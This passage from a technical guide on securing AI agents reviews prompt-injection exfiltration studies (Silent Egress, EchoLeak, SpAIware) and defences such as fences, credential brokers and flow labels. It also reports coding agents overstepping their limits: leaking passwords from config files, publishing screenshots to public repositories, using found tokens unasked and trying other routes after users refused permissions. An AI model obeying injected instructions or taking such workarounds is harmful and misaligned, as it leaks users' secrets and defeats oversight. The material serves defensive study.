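Attacks on products show that a leak is possible, but a controlled experiment can also measure how often it happens. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an agent around a small, open 7-billion-parameter model and placed secret data in its context. The user always asked the agent to summarise a web page. The program automatically added the page's title, description and text to the context, and one of these contained an injection.

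The researchers varied the position of the injection on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the injection requested the secret in one piece or in fragments. They ran each of the 16 resulting combinations 30 times.

An attack counted as successful if a request reached a server standing in for the attacker's, whatever the agent told the user. This is a better measure than reading the replies because it records what was actually sent. It also had no false positives in 120 runs with harmless pages.

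Requests reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final reply looked harmless, so a filter that inspected only the reply would have missed them. Injections that requested the secret in one piece succeeded about 99% of the time. Those that requested fragments succeeded about 77% of the time, because the model made more mistakes with the longer instructions. Fragments were harder to recognise, however. The first request contained detectable secret data in 96.7% of the single-piece runs but only 26.3% of the fragment runs. The paper gives a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests together, which is impossible under its own definition, so its numbers on fragments need some caution.

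Lan and colleagues then tested defences against one of the most successful versions of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent attempted the request | Runs in which it reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction to treat web content as data | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
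| Allow-list of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Blocking of suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Search for words such as "password" in the address | 23.3% | 0% |
| Search for random-looking strings in the address | 0% | 0% |

The allow-list gave the clearest result, with ordinary code blocking the theft each time the model attempted it. But the attacker's domain in this test was plainly outside the list, and EchoLeak shows that an allow-list can be bypassed when a permitted service forwards requests. The tags made no difference, which is evidence against Reddy and Gujral's suggestion of wrapping external email in them, at least for a model this small.

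The two searches at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. A filter that checks calls as the agent makes them shouldn't affect how often the agent attempts them, yet the attempts fell sharply. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings while such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how the model would detect the monitoring. In the last test the filter had no requests to block, so the zero is not evidence that the filter works.

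The researchers call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple injections, but they acknowledge that they favoured the attacker by putting the secret directly in the context and giving the model minimal standing instructions. These choices bias the rates in opposite directions, so 88.1% is not an estimate for any deployed agent. The researchers suspect that larger models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions better. The failed attacks on Anthropic's coding agent that Willison cites suggest that training and other defences can outweigh this effect. The finding most likely to apply to deployed agents is that a harmless reply is poor evidence that the agent did no harm during the run.

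### Leaks without an attacker

Coding agents have also leaked data while trying to finish a legitimate task. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a case, published in November, in which an agent could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected all the settings stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read whole configuration files, leaking production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. The agent admitted the leak, but only after the passwords had been exposed. The account, including the session count, appears to rest on material from NordLayer, a security vendor.

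Similar reports suggest this was not an isolated event, though each is weak evidence alone. In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user of Google's coding agent reports that it read a local settings file, printed the access tokens it found there and used them to contact a messaging service. Roleke, a blogger, planted realistic secrets in six software projects and recorded what several coding agents sent to the companies hosting their models. When asked to help set up a project, every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run. In that test, the agent loop itself sent the secrets out, which no filter on the model's output can prevent.

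Instructions are a weak remedy. According to the title of eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), the agent can do this "even if you tell it not to". The post explains that developers would ideally use test credentials on their machines, but many smaller services don't offer any, so real secrets end up there. A credential broker would keep the real credentials out of the agent's reach.

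In the PixelLeak case, developers asked coding agents to attach before-and-after screenshots to proposed changes so that colleagues could review them. GitHub lets people upload such images through a web browser, but the agents worked from a command line and could not upload them that way. Many instead created a public repository and put the screenshots there. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, counts more than 13,000 internal images exposed this way, from over 300 organisations. Some showed billing records, and others showed unreleased features.

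The companies' checks were in the wrong place. In 93% of cases the images were in an employee's personal account, where a security team watching the company's own account would not see them. Secret scanners did not help much either, because they scan text rather than images. At one software company, more than a dozen agents adopted the workaround as standard procedure within a week, and they uploaded over a thousand images and recordings.

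All these figures come from Glow, which sells security software for AI on employees' computers. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) gives the same numbers, but it is a press report of Glow's research and does not independently confirm them. Glow did reproduce the behaviour in its laboratory with a toy project, and the agent's recorded reasoning supports Glow's explanation. The recorded reason for creating a public repository was that reviewers would not be able to see images stored in the private one.

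A check can even create a leak. Anthropic's Claude Code asks users to approve commands and can remember an approval by saving the command to a file, including any password the command contains. Developers have published these files with their code. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security vendor Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories.

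### Where each leak could have been prevented

The last column of this table is a judgement based on how each leak happened. Most of the measures in it have a drawback, usually that the agent can no longer do a certain task.

| Case | Check that came too late or was missing | Earliest point of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Link filter and browser policy | Before the read: leave outside emails out of searches about internal work |
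| ShadowLeak | Inspection of the report or of the employer's network | Before the read: switch off web browsing before the agent opens the inbox |
| GitHub MCP | User approval of each call | Before the read: limit the session to one repository |
| Agentforce (SalesBleed) | Redaction of untrusted addresses | Before the read: give the agent that handles form entries no access to other customers' records |
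| Claude for Chrome | User permission, absent in "Act without asking" mode | Before the read: verify that the click is genuine |
| Silent Egress | Inspection of the final reply | Before the read: keep the secret out of the context. The earliest successful measure tested was an allow-list before the tool call |
| Configuration files | The agent's own admission | Before the read: supply only the settings that the review needs |
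| PixelLeak | Text scanners and monitoring of the company's own account | Before the tool call: refuse to create or upload to a public repository, since the task requires the screenshots |

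## Restrict the agent's tools before it reads untrusted content

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the GitHub attack all depended on the agent being able to send data out after reading a stranger's text. A fence is a rule that removes that ability by withdrawing tools from the agent at a set point in its run. A program outside the model enforces the rule, so no wording in an email can change it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the underlying principle that after an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way of triggering a harmful action.

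### Finding the right point

The designer first lists the agent's tools and checks each one against the three conditions of the lethal trifecta. Willison warns that an agent can send data out in almost limitless ways, since any tool that can load an image or offer the user a link can do it. For Alice's agent, the list looks like this.

| Tool | Reads private data | Reads untrusted content | Can send data out |
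|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer file | Yes | Possibly, if customers typed any of it | No |
| Service key | Yes | No | No |
| Email sending | No | No | Yes |
| Web fetching | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent's memory belongs on the list too, because it may hold secrets or an attacker's text from earlier sessions.

Next, the designer puts the steps of the task in order. Alice's agent reads three emails, writes a summary and sends it. Even the first email counts as untrusted, whoever sent it, because nobody knows in advance which email is hostile. Before the agent reads it, the program should withdraw every tool an injection could use, including access to the customer file and the key. Reading those sends nothing out, but Dongol treats any data that an injection could fetch as if it were already in the agent's memory.

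The program that enforces this can be very simple. It only has to record whether the agent has read untrusted content, just as the monitor for Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file only has to record whether a read has happened.

OpenAI's coding agent works similarly when it runs in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. The program then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work without network access unless the user has enabled it. By default, then, an agent that follows an instruction hidden in the code it reads can't access the secrets or the network. The setup phase needs separate protection because a malicious software package installed then could steal the secrets without involving a model.

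### Comparing the agent with one that ignores injections

To show that restricting an agent's tools prevents leaks, a designer needs to define a leak. Noninterference would count anything the attacker receives that depends on private data as a leak, which is too strict for a useful agent. Suppose Alice tells her agent to answer emailed meeting requests with her free times. Anyone who sends a request learns something about her calendar, so the agent violates noninterference even though it does what she intends. The designer could instead list what the agent may release, but each task would need its own list.

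A definition called relative security uses the task itself as the standard. Researchers first developed it for programs on processors that run instructions before knowing whether they are needed, and in November 2026 Dongol applied it to AI agents. Dongol's version compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent shares every leak it has. To put this in simplified form, let *s* and *s′* be two possible values of the private data, including anything in memory at the start, and let *a* be the content the attacker sends. Then for all *s*, *s′* and *a*,

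$$\mathrm{view}_{\mathrm{agent}}(s,a)\neq\mathrm{view}_{\mathrm{agent}}(s',a)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists a'\colon\ \mathrm{view}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a')\neq\mathrm{view}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s',a'),$$

where view is what the attacker observes. In words, if the attacker can tell two secrets apart by sending an injection, some input must also let the attacker tell them apart when the model ignores injections.

The input *a′* can differ from *a*. Suppose an attacker's email contains the instruction "send your calendar" and the agent obeys. This satisfies the definition, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. The agent violates the definition if it also sends a password reset code that the email asked for, because no genuine request would have produced the code.

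The definition can miss a large leak when the task already allows a small one. Suppose a task lets an outsider guess a secret number once and answers whether the guess is right. An outsider could tell any two numbers apart with the right guess, so under the definition, an injection that sends out the whole number adds no new leak. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case, and the result for fences below meets it. The definition also always passes a monitor that refuses every call, because the reference agent loses the same tools. A designer therefore has to separately measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes with its defences on.

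### Late, middle and early fences

Dongol compares three positions for a fence in a run that reads both an attacker's email and a secret.

If the restriction comes late, the agent reads the email with the injected instruction, then reads the secret, and only then loses the send tool. Between the last two steps, the context holds both the instruction and the secret while the tool still works, so a single injected call can send the secret out.

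A middle fence removes the agent's send tool after it reads the email but before it reads the secret. This protects the secret, but the agent can follow instructions in the email before it loses the tool. It could send out anything already in memory, such as a customer's details from last week's session.

An early fence removes the agent's send tool before the agent reads the email, so the model can never send anything once it has the email's instruction. A monitor can achieve the same by removing the tool in the same step that admits the email. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) therefore defines a fence as withdrawing the tools "at or before" the first untrusted read.

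Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, within one session, an agent have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta adds that an agent can safely switch from one pair to another partway through. For example, it could browse the web without private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. This protects the internal systems, but while the agent browses, anything private in its memory or in the user's original request is exposed.

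### The fence theorem and its assumptions

According to Dongol's fence theorem, an agent is relatively secure if its monitor permanently withdraws, at the first untrusted read, every tool an injection can call. This holds for every plan, even if the model treats any text as an instruction. The agent differs from the reference agent only in the extra calls it can make after reading untrusted content. The monitor refuses all of these calls, and the refusals have no effect the attacker can see. Every other step is the same in both agents, so the attacker receives the same messages in the same order. If the plan sends nothing the attacker can see, the fence even achieves noninterference.

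Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, verified the theorem, so the remaining doubt is whether a real agent meets its assumptions.

| Assumption | How a real agent can violate it |
|---|---|
| A trusted planner fixes the plan before the first untrusted read, and ordinary code carries it out | The model chooses each call as it goes |
| Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor | The agent uses a browser that the monitor does not control |
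| Each injection is a single tool call | The injection alters a value that the plan later sends |
| When the model obeys does not depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers | The model obeys only if the key starts with 1 |
| A tool's reply does not depend on the request | The agent queries a search engine that the attacker runs |
| The attacker cannot see refused calls | An error message or public log reveals them |
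| The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing | The attacker measures when replies arrive |

Alice's agent violates the first assumption because its model decides what to do next after each result. A fence would still block its fetch call, but the theorem would not apply, since there is no reference agent without a plan. The agent would meet the assumption only if a planner turned Alice's request into fixed steps before the agent opened any email.

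The single-call assumption is probably the hardest to meet. Dongol gives the example of a plan that reads an email and sends its text back to the sender. An injected program replaces the stored text with a secret, and the plan's own send call delivers it. The fence cannot stop this, because the plan needs the send tool. One remedy is to run injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes. The fence would also have to cover reads as well as calls, because a program could otherwise fetch one of two pages from the attacker's server depending on a secret bit, and the attacker could read the bit from the server's log.

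The timing assumption is easier to relax. The theorem also covers an attacker who times the agent, as long as the plan's sequence of steps does not depend on the secrets.

### What the fence costs Alice

With an early fence, Alice's agent loses the fetch and send tools, and access to the customer file and the key, before it opens the first email. Even if the model obeys every instruction it reads, including the hidden paragraph, and requests the key, the monitor blocks the request and the theft fails.

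But the manager doesn't get the summary, because the agent has to read the emails before writing it and can't send anything after reading them. The GitHub attack raises the same difficulty. Dongol shows that a fence on creating pull requests, which are proposed code changes, would have blocked the theft. But a user who asks an agent to deal with reported problems may want a pull request, and the fence would block that too.

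Restricting a tool's arguments instead of removing the tool can still leak data. For example, an allow-list might let the fetch tool request only a newsletter's address. An injected prompt could make the model fetch the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and the attacker's address if it is 1. The monitor blocks the request to the attacker's address, so anyone who can see whether the newsletter request arrives learns the bit.

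The designer could fix the send tool's recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that plans two calls before reading anything, one to read today's calendar and one to email it to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar cannot add a call or change the address, but it can change the email's text in any way. If Alice's agent worked this way and could not read the key or the customer file, the attacker could get neither, but could still make the summary false. The designer would need finer control over the message's content to prevent that, or to let the agent use private data in what it sends.

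### Asking Alice to approve

Alice could also approve the email before it goes out, but Dongol shows that this works only if she approves the exact message. Suppose she has written a reply and approves one use of the send tool. Before the plan sends her reply, the model can obey the attacker's email and use the approval to send out private data. The monitor then refuses her reply because the agent has already used the approval.

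If Alice approves exact arguments, the monitor stores the recipient and text she saw and allows one call that matches them. An injected call containing the key does not match, so the monitor refuses it. Dongol proves that the content and order of the messages then reveal no more to the attacker than the reference agent does. The proof covers every injection that tries to send a message, as long as the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever.

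The timing of an approved reply can still reveal private data. Suppose the attacker asks a question to which Alice approves the answer "yes", and also injects an instruction to send the agent's stored answer to another question, whether a colleague is on leave. If the stored answer is also "yes", the injected call matches the approval and goes out slightly before the planned reply would have. If it is "no", the monitor blocks the injected call and the reply arrives at its usual time. An attacker who can measure the difference learns whether the colleague is on leave. This matters little for a 128-bit key, because Alice is very unlikely to approve a reply that happens to match it.

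Exact arguments also help only if they show what the action will do. The text and recipient of an email mostly do, but a command to run a script doesn't show what the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the effect clear.

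### Approval fatigue

Approval depends on someone reading the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention as they approve more actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

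Anthropic published these figures to support replacing user approval with its own automated review, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes did not change.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found similar problems among people without software backgrounds. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action still approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. Excluding that call, the rate was about 32%. About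 a third of participants let the assistant read private messages.

Yan also tested standing rules, which let participants decide in advance whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each kind of action. The group with standing rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the group that decided on each action individually, by about 20 percentage points. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan put all later recruits in the standing-rules group, so assignment was not fully random.

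Refusing a permission request isn't always enough to restrict an agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interviewee says that after they refused several permissions, the agent tried another approach, and they could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Restricting its tools beforehand avoids this if the restriction covers every tool that can produce the same effect.

These findings are a reason to ask for approval rarely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or the plans may be wrong more often. A user who approves a plan before the first email also can't see what the summary will contain. A sensible arrangement for Alice is that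 the fence blocks everything else without asking her, and she approves only the finished email to her manager.

### Splitting the task between sessions

An agent that does more than one task eventually needs its tools back, but returning them in the same session is unsafe. Dongol describes an agent that repeatedly reads a private report from Alice and then an email. If the agent regains its send tool with each new report, the model can obey instructions in the previous email, which is still in its context, and send out the new report. The agent should therefore get its tools back only in a fresh session with an empty context. This extends the fence theorem to agents that run indefinitely, again provided that the model does not obey injections forever.

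*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a similar rule. Once an agent has read untrusted content, the program marks the model as contaminated. The model can still summarise or classify text, but the program blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them. The agent regains its tools only after a context reset or a release procedure outside the model.

A fresh session must also be free of anything the attacker wrote. In the SpAIware attack, published in 2024, a document made ChatGPT save an instruction to its long-term memory. ChatGPT loaded that memory into every later conversation, and the instruction made it leak the user's messages through image URLs. Dongol shows that a fence blocks this attack if the monitor treats loading the memory as an untrusted read.

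Alice's task can be split this way. In the first session, the model receives the three emails but has no tools and cannot access the customer file or the key, so the attacker gets neither. The model writes the summary, and the program saves it and ends the session. The program then sends the saved text to the manager, whose address Alice supplied at the start. The attacker's email may have influenced the summary, so no model should read it before the program sends it. A second model that polished the wording would be reading untrusted content and would need restrictions too.

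The attacker can still affect the summary, which might misreport the other two emails or contain an instruction aimed at an agent that the manager uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest processing each document in a separate session so that a malicious one cannot influence how the model handles the others. Ordinary code could then join the three summaries. The attacker's email could still make the model summarize that email falsely, and the model could still mention a colleague's medical leave from a genuine email.

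Splitting does not work if the agent must combine an outsider's words with private data and send the result back. To answer the supplier's query from the customer file, for example, the agent has to use the query to find the right record, then include information from it in the reply. When a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta recommends against letting the agent act without approval from a person or another reliable check.

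## Keep credentials where the agent cannot read them

The agent doesn't need the service key to summarize three emails, so the program can withdraw the key before the agent reads anything. But many tasks do need a key. Suppose the service key opens the company's order service, and Alice wants the summary to include the status of any order the emails mention. The agent must then use the key after reading the attacker's email, so withdrawing it beforehand would make the task impossible.

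The designer can still limit what the key permits and hide its value from the agent. Neither measure replaces the other. Hiding the key stops it from leaking through the agent, but an injected agent can still use it for anything it permits. If the key is tightly limited but not hidden, it may leak, though a thief gains little from it.

### Limiting what a credential permits

Most services issue bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, from any computer. A designer can restrict such a credential in four ways.

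| Limit | What it fixes | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The actions and data the credential covers | Anything within the scope |
| Lifetime | When it stops working | Act before it expires |
| Audience | Which service accepts it | Use it at that service |
| Acting user | Whose permissions apply | Anything that user may do |

Token scope matters most in the GitHub attack, where an agent following injected instructions copied private code into a public repository. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) attributes the leak to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. If the token had covered only the public repository, the agent could have followed the same instructions but would have found no private code to copy.

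Under the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, clients should request only the permissions they need. Each token must be issued for a specific server, and servers must reject tokens issued for another. But permissions can build up during a session, because when a server refuses a request that the token doesn't cover, the client asks for a new token with the missing permission plus everything it had requested before. The protocol also makes these rules optional, and its guidance for servers that run on the user's own computer is to take credentials from the environment instead, where other programs may be able to read them.

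A service can also bind a token to its holder, so that the token works only with a second key that stays on the original machine. This prevents a thief on another computer from using the token, but it does not stop an agent hijacked by prompt injection, because the agent's requests come from the original machine.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) combined several of these limits in a program that issues narrow, short-lived, holder-bound tokens and checks them before each tool call. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled a sub-agent, an agent to which another had passed part of its task. With an ordinary bearer token, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. With the narrowed tokens, it could perform 1.5 on average, exactly what its part of the task required. The result therefore mostly confirms that the code enforces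 the limits it receives. It does not show whether anyone can write such tight limits for real work. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

### Keys in environment variables and files

Kim and colleagues found that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables. These are settings that a program inherits when it starts, so any script the agent runs can usually read them. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent had 12 keys in a file that runs whenever a command line opens, and another kept all its credentials in a file that every process on the machine could read. Maiti is an executive at the healthcare company Commure and runs a security firm.

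Keys stored this way are exposed even without a prompt injection. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan describes, malicious versions of a popular software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious versions also started the AI tools they found there and used them to search for secrets.

Chen and colleagues studied how such keys reach the model through agent skills. They searched the code and descriptions of a random tenth of one marketplace's skills for signs of careless or malicious credential handling, then ran the 3,156 remaining candidates in a sandbox that contained fake keys. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with an injection in the content it read. A unique marker in each fake key let the researchers trace a leak to the skill responsible. Reviewers examined 1,427 suspicious skills by hand and judged 437 careless and 83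 malicious.

Printed output caused most of the careless leaks. One skill for Google's office software, for example, printed the user's access tokens in full. Another 18% of the problems in careless skills were keys that developers had written directly into the code. Of the careless skills, 200 leaked regularly on ordinary tasks without an attacker, and the other 237 leaked only or mainly when the content included an injection. The sample came from one marketplace, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

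### One request through a broker

A credential broker removes the key from all these places. If Alice's agent needs the status of an order, the request could go as follows.

1. The model outputs a tool call that names the order service and gives an order number. The call contains no key.
2. The agent's program passes the call to the broker, which runs as a separate process. The broker checks which session the call came from and whether that session still has permission.
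3. The broker compares the request with its policy, including the service's address, the operation and the number of calls so far. It refuses anything that doesn't match.
4. The broker adds the key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
5. The broker removes any copy of the key that it recognises in the response.
6. The program appends the order's status to the context.

If the key were in an environment variable, a script the agent runs would read it, build the request and set the destination. Nothing outside the agent would check the request before the key was sent, and one careless print command would put the key in the agent's context.

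Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a working system that keeps credentials from agents in a sandbox. The sandbox contains only a placeholder, and a proxy on the user's computer replaces it with the real key in encrypted requests to approved domains. A script that prints its environment therefore prints the placeholder. If Alice's agent followed the hidden paragraph and sent what it found to the attacker's server, the attacker would receive the placeholder.

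This works only if the model cannot deceive the broker about the destination. Ganesan takes the solution from passkeys, which replace passwords for people. The browser gives the passkey the address of the site it is connected to, so a convincing fake site gets nothing the real one would accept. In Ganesan's design, the program that runs the agent reads the destination from the live connection, and each service has its own key, which no other service accepts. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

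The agent must also be unable to alter the broker. Docker lets the proxy obtain keys by running a helper program on the user's computer, and tells users to keep the helper outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise a prompt-injected agent could rewrite the helper and wait for the proxy to run it.

### What tests of brokers have measured

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their employer. In each of two experiments in September 2026, they ran code inside the product's sandbox and gave it access to one outside service.

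In one experiment, the code asked GitHub which account it was using. GitHub identified the account, although the code had supplied no key. The researchers found no key in the environment variables, the usual credential files or the request the code had prepared. Across the two experiments, the code also contacted three websites that repeat whatever they receive, and none of them returned a key. All 16 security checks passed.

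In the other experiment, the connection failed because an economic data service required its key in the web address, but the vault was set up to put it in a header, a separate part of the request. The service rejected the request and no key leaked, so the only harm was that the user's tool didn't work.

Kenney and colleagues ran a fixed list of checks, and no attacker tried to influence a model. They did not test redirects, in which an approved server sends a request on to another address, and their search for known key formats could have missed an unfamiliar one. They also scored eight threats by judgement, before and after adding the vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because hiding a key does not reduce the access it gives.

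*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) compares its broker with two systems that give the agent its secrets directly. When a prompt asked for a web service key, the key appeared in the agent's visible output in every trial of the two direct systems and in no trial of CapSeal. The trials used fixed prompts and scripted drivers, so the results don't estimate how often a deployed model would reveal a key. None of the three systems revealed its login keys for remote machines.

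Jin and colleagues also tried to make each system use its key for a forbidden host, path or command. No attempt succeeded against any of the three, including the two without a broker. This test is therefore no evidence that CapSeal's checks reduce misuse. CapSeal completed every legitimate task and added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request, so speed is a poor reason to avoid a broker.

Together, these tests support the narrow conclusion that an agent cannot print a key it never receives. They provide little evidence about what a prompt-injected agent can do with a key it cannot see.

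### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer run by the company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

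An agent with a broker is in a similar position. Alice's request and the attacker's email both influence the agent's calls, and the broker adds the same key whichever one prompted the call. The attacker can rewrite the hidden paragraph to ask for every order from the past year instead of the key. The broker then fulfils a well-formed request from Alice's agent to the right service. The agent can send the list to the attacker with its fetch tool, which needs no key. Maiti says that an attacker who takes over an agent gains access to the proxy but not to the raw credentials.

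*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a narrower definition. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for a user, and

$$(\mathrm{user},\mathrm{target})\notin R \quad\text{but}\quad (\mathrm{agent},\mathrm{target})\in R.$$

For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see salaries might ask an agent that can read the personnel database to list them. The remedy is to have the agent use the employee's permissions instead of its own. This is worth doing, but it doesn't protect Alice. She is allowed to look up orders, so a request in her name is within her permissions even if the attacker's email prompted it.

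A broker would not have stopped the GitHub attack either. Every call went to GitHub with a valid token, so a broker that checked only the destination would have added the token each time.

An agent may still be able to use a key that it cannot read. Docker's sandboxes, for example, can forward requests to a program on the user's computer that holds login keys for remote machines and signs messages with them. Code in the sandbox cannot copy a key, but it can request signatures. Jin and colleagues rejected this arrangement because the agent would still have a powerful channel whose misuse is hard to limit. CapSeal's broker instead checks that the remote machine is the expected one, logs in itself, and runs one of a few approved commands.

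### Rules for each request

To limit misuse, the broker has to approve specific operations instead of passing on any request to an approved service. CapSeal does this by giving the agent a handle, a reference that works only in the current session and only for one kind of request. The handle can fix the method, host and path, and require the request body to fit a declared structure. An agent with a handle for reading an order's status cannot use it to cancel the order.

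Even when a developer fixes the operation in advance, the model still chooses the values. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether a call with particular values is allowed. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant account, LangChain carried out a call that changed the merchant's payout account to the attacker's.

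Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the attacker's account was not on a list the operator had written. ScopeGate also limits payment amounts and refuses any tool it has no rule for. It denied all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. The designer ran these tests and they were small, but one exposed a flaw in an earlier version. That version refused amounts above the ceiling, but it let through a special value meaning "not a number" because that value does not count as greater than any number. The current version accepts only finite numbers within the permitted range.

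The list has to come from a source the model cannot influence. If a model wrote or updated it, a prompt injection could make the model add the attacker's account and then request the payment.

A list of permitted values works well for a merchant with one bank account, because the operator knows the correct value in advance. Alice's case is harder because the order numbers come from the emails, so the attacker can choose which order the agent looks up. The broker could allow three lookups per run and return only each order's status, leaving out prices and addresses. An attacker who knew a valid order number could still learn that order's status if the agent had an open sink, but could not obtain the year's orders.

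In Ganesan's design, a person uses their own device to approve actions with more serious consequences. The device signs the exact action, which gives the same protection as approving an exact email and carries the same risk of approval fatigue.

More rules will not settle every case. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a decision about a tool call needs a record of who delegated authority to whom and a record of where the content that prompted the call came from. A broker that checks only sessions, services and values has only the first. It can confirm that Alice's agent may look up an order, but not whether Alice or a stranger's email prompted the lookup.

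### When the response contains a secret

A broker that keeps a key out of the agent's request can still let the agent see it in the response. Some services return error messages that repeat the request headers, including the key the broker added. An injected agent could send a malformed request to trigger such an error. The vault study does not rule this out, because the websites that echoed requests were not approved to receive the key.

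Docker's proxy searches responses for custom secrets it has inserted and masks any it finds, whether in the original text or in one of three common encodings. Docker warns that this cannot guarantee secrecy, since a service might split a secret across separate fields, and the proxy does not inspect some kinds of connection. Masking relies on string matching, so it has the same weakness as an output filter that looks for a known key. But it acts before the text reaches the model, and because the operator chose the service that sends the response, most leaks it has to catch are accidental.

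The proxy also cannot mask a secret it has never held. Logging in to a service often produces new access tokens, like those the Google skill printed. Docker therefore handles supported logins on the user's computer and gives the sandbox a placeholder, though developers can turn this protection off. If a service lets users create new keys, the broker should block this unless the task requires it. Otherwise a prompt-injected agent could request a new key and read it in the reply.

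### Data the agent has to read

With a broker, an injected agent cannot send the 128-bit service key to the attacker, provided that no response reveals it. The broker does not protect the customer file in this way. If Alice wants only a summary, a narrow credential can deny the agent access to the file. If she wants the agent to answer the supplier's query from the file, the agent needs at least one customer's record, and a narrow credential can only block access to the others.

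The broker can keep a key hidden from the model because the order service checks the key and the model needs only the result. But the model must receive a customer's record to write an answer from it. Once the record is in the context beside the attacker's email, the broker can no longer control it, and the agent can copy it into any message it can still send.

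## Label data and check every flow before a tool is called

Information-flow control attaches restrictions to data, so they still apply after the model has read a customer's record. Each piece of data has a label that records who may read it and how far its source is trusted. Anything the agent produces from the data inherits that label, and ordinary code checks the label before each tool call.

### Denning's lattice

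The mathematics comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976), which puts every file and variable in a security class and defines an order and a join on the classes. In today's notation, A ⊑ B means that data in class A may flow into class B. The join, A ⊔ B, is the class of anything a program computes from data in A and data in B.

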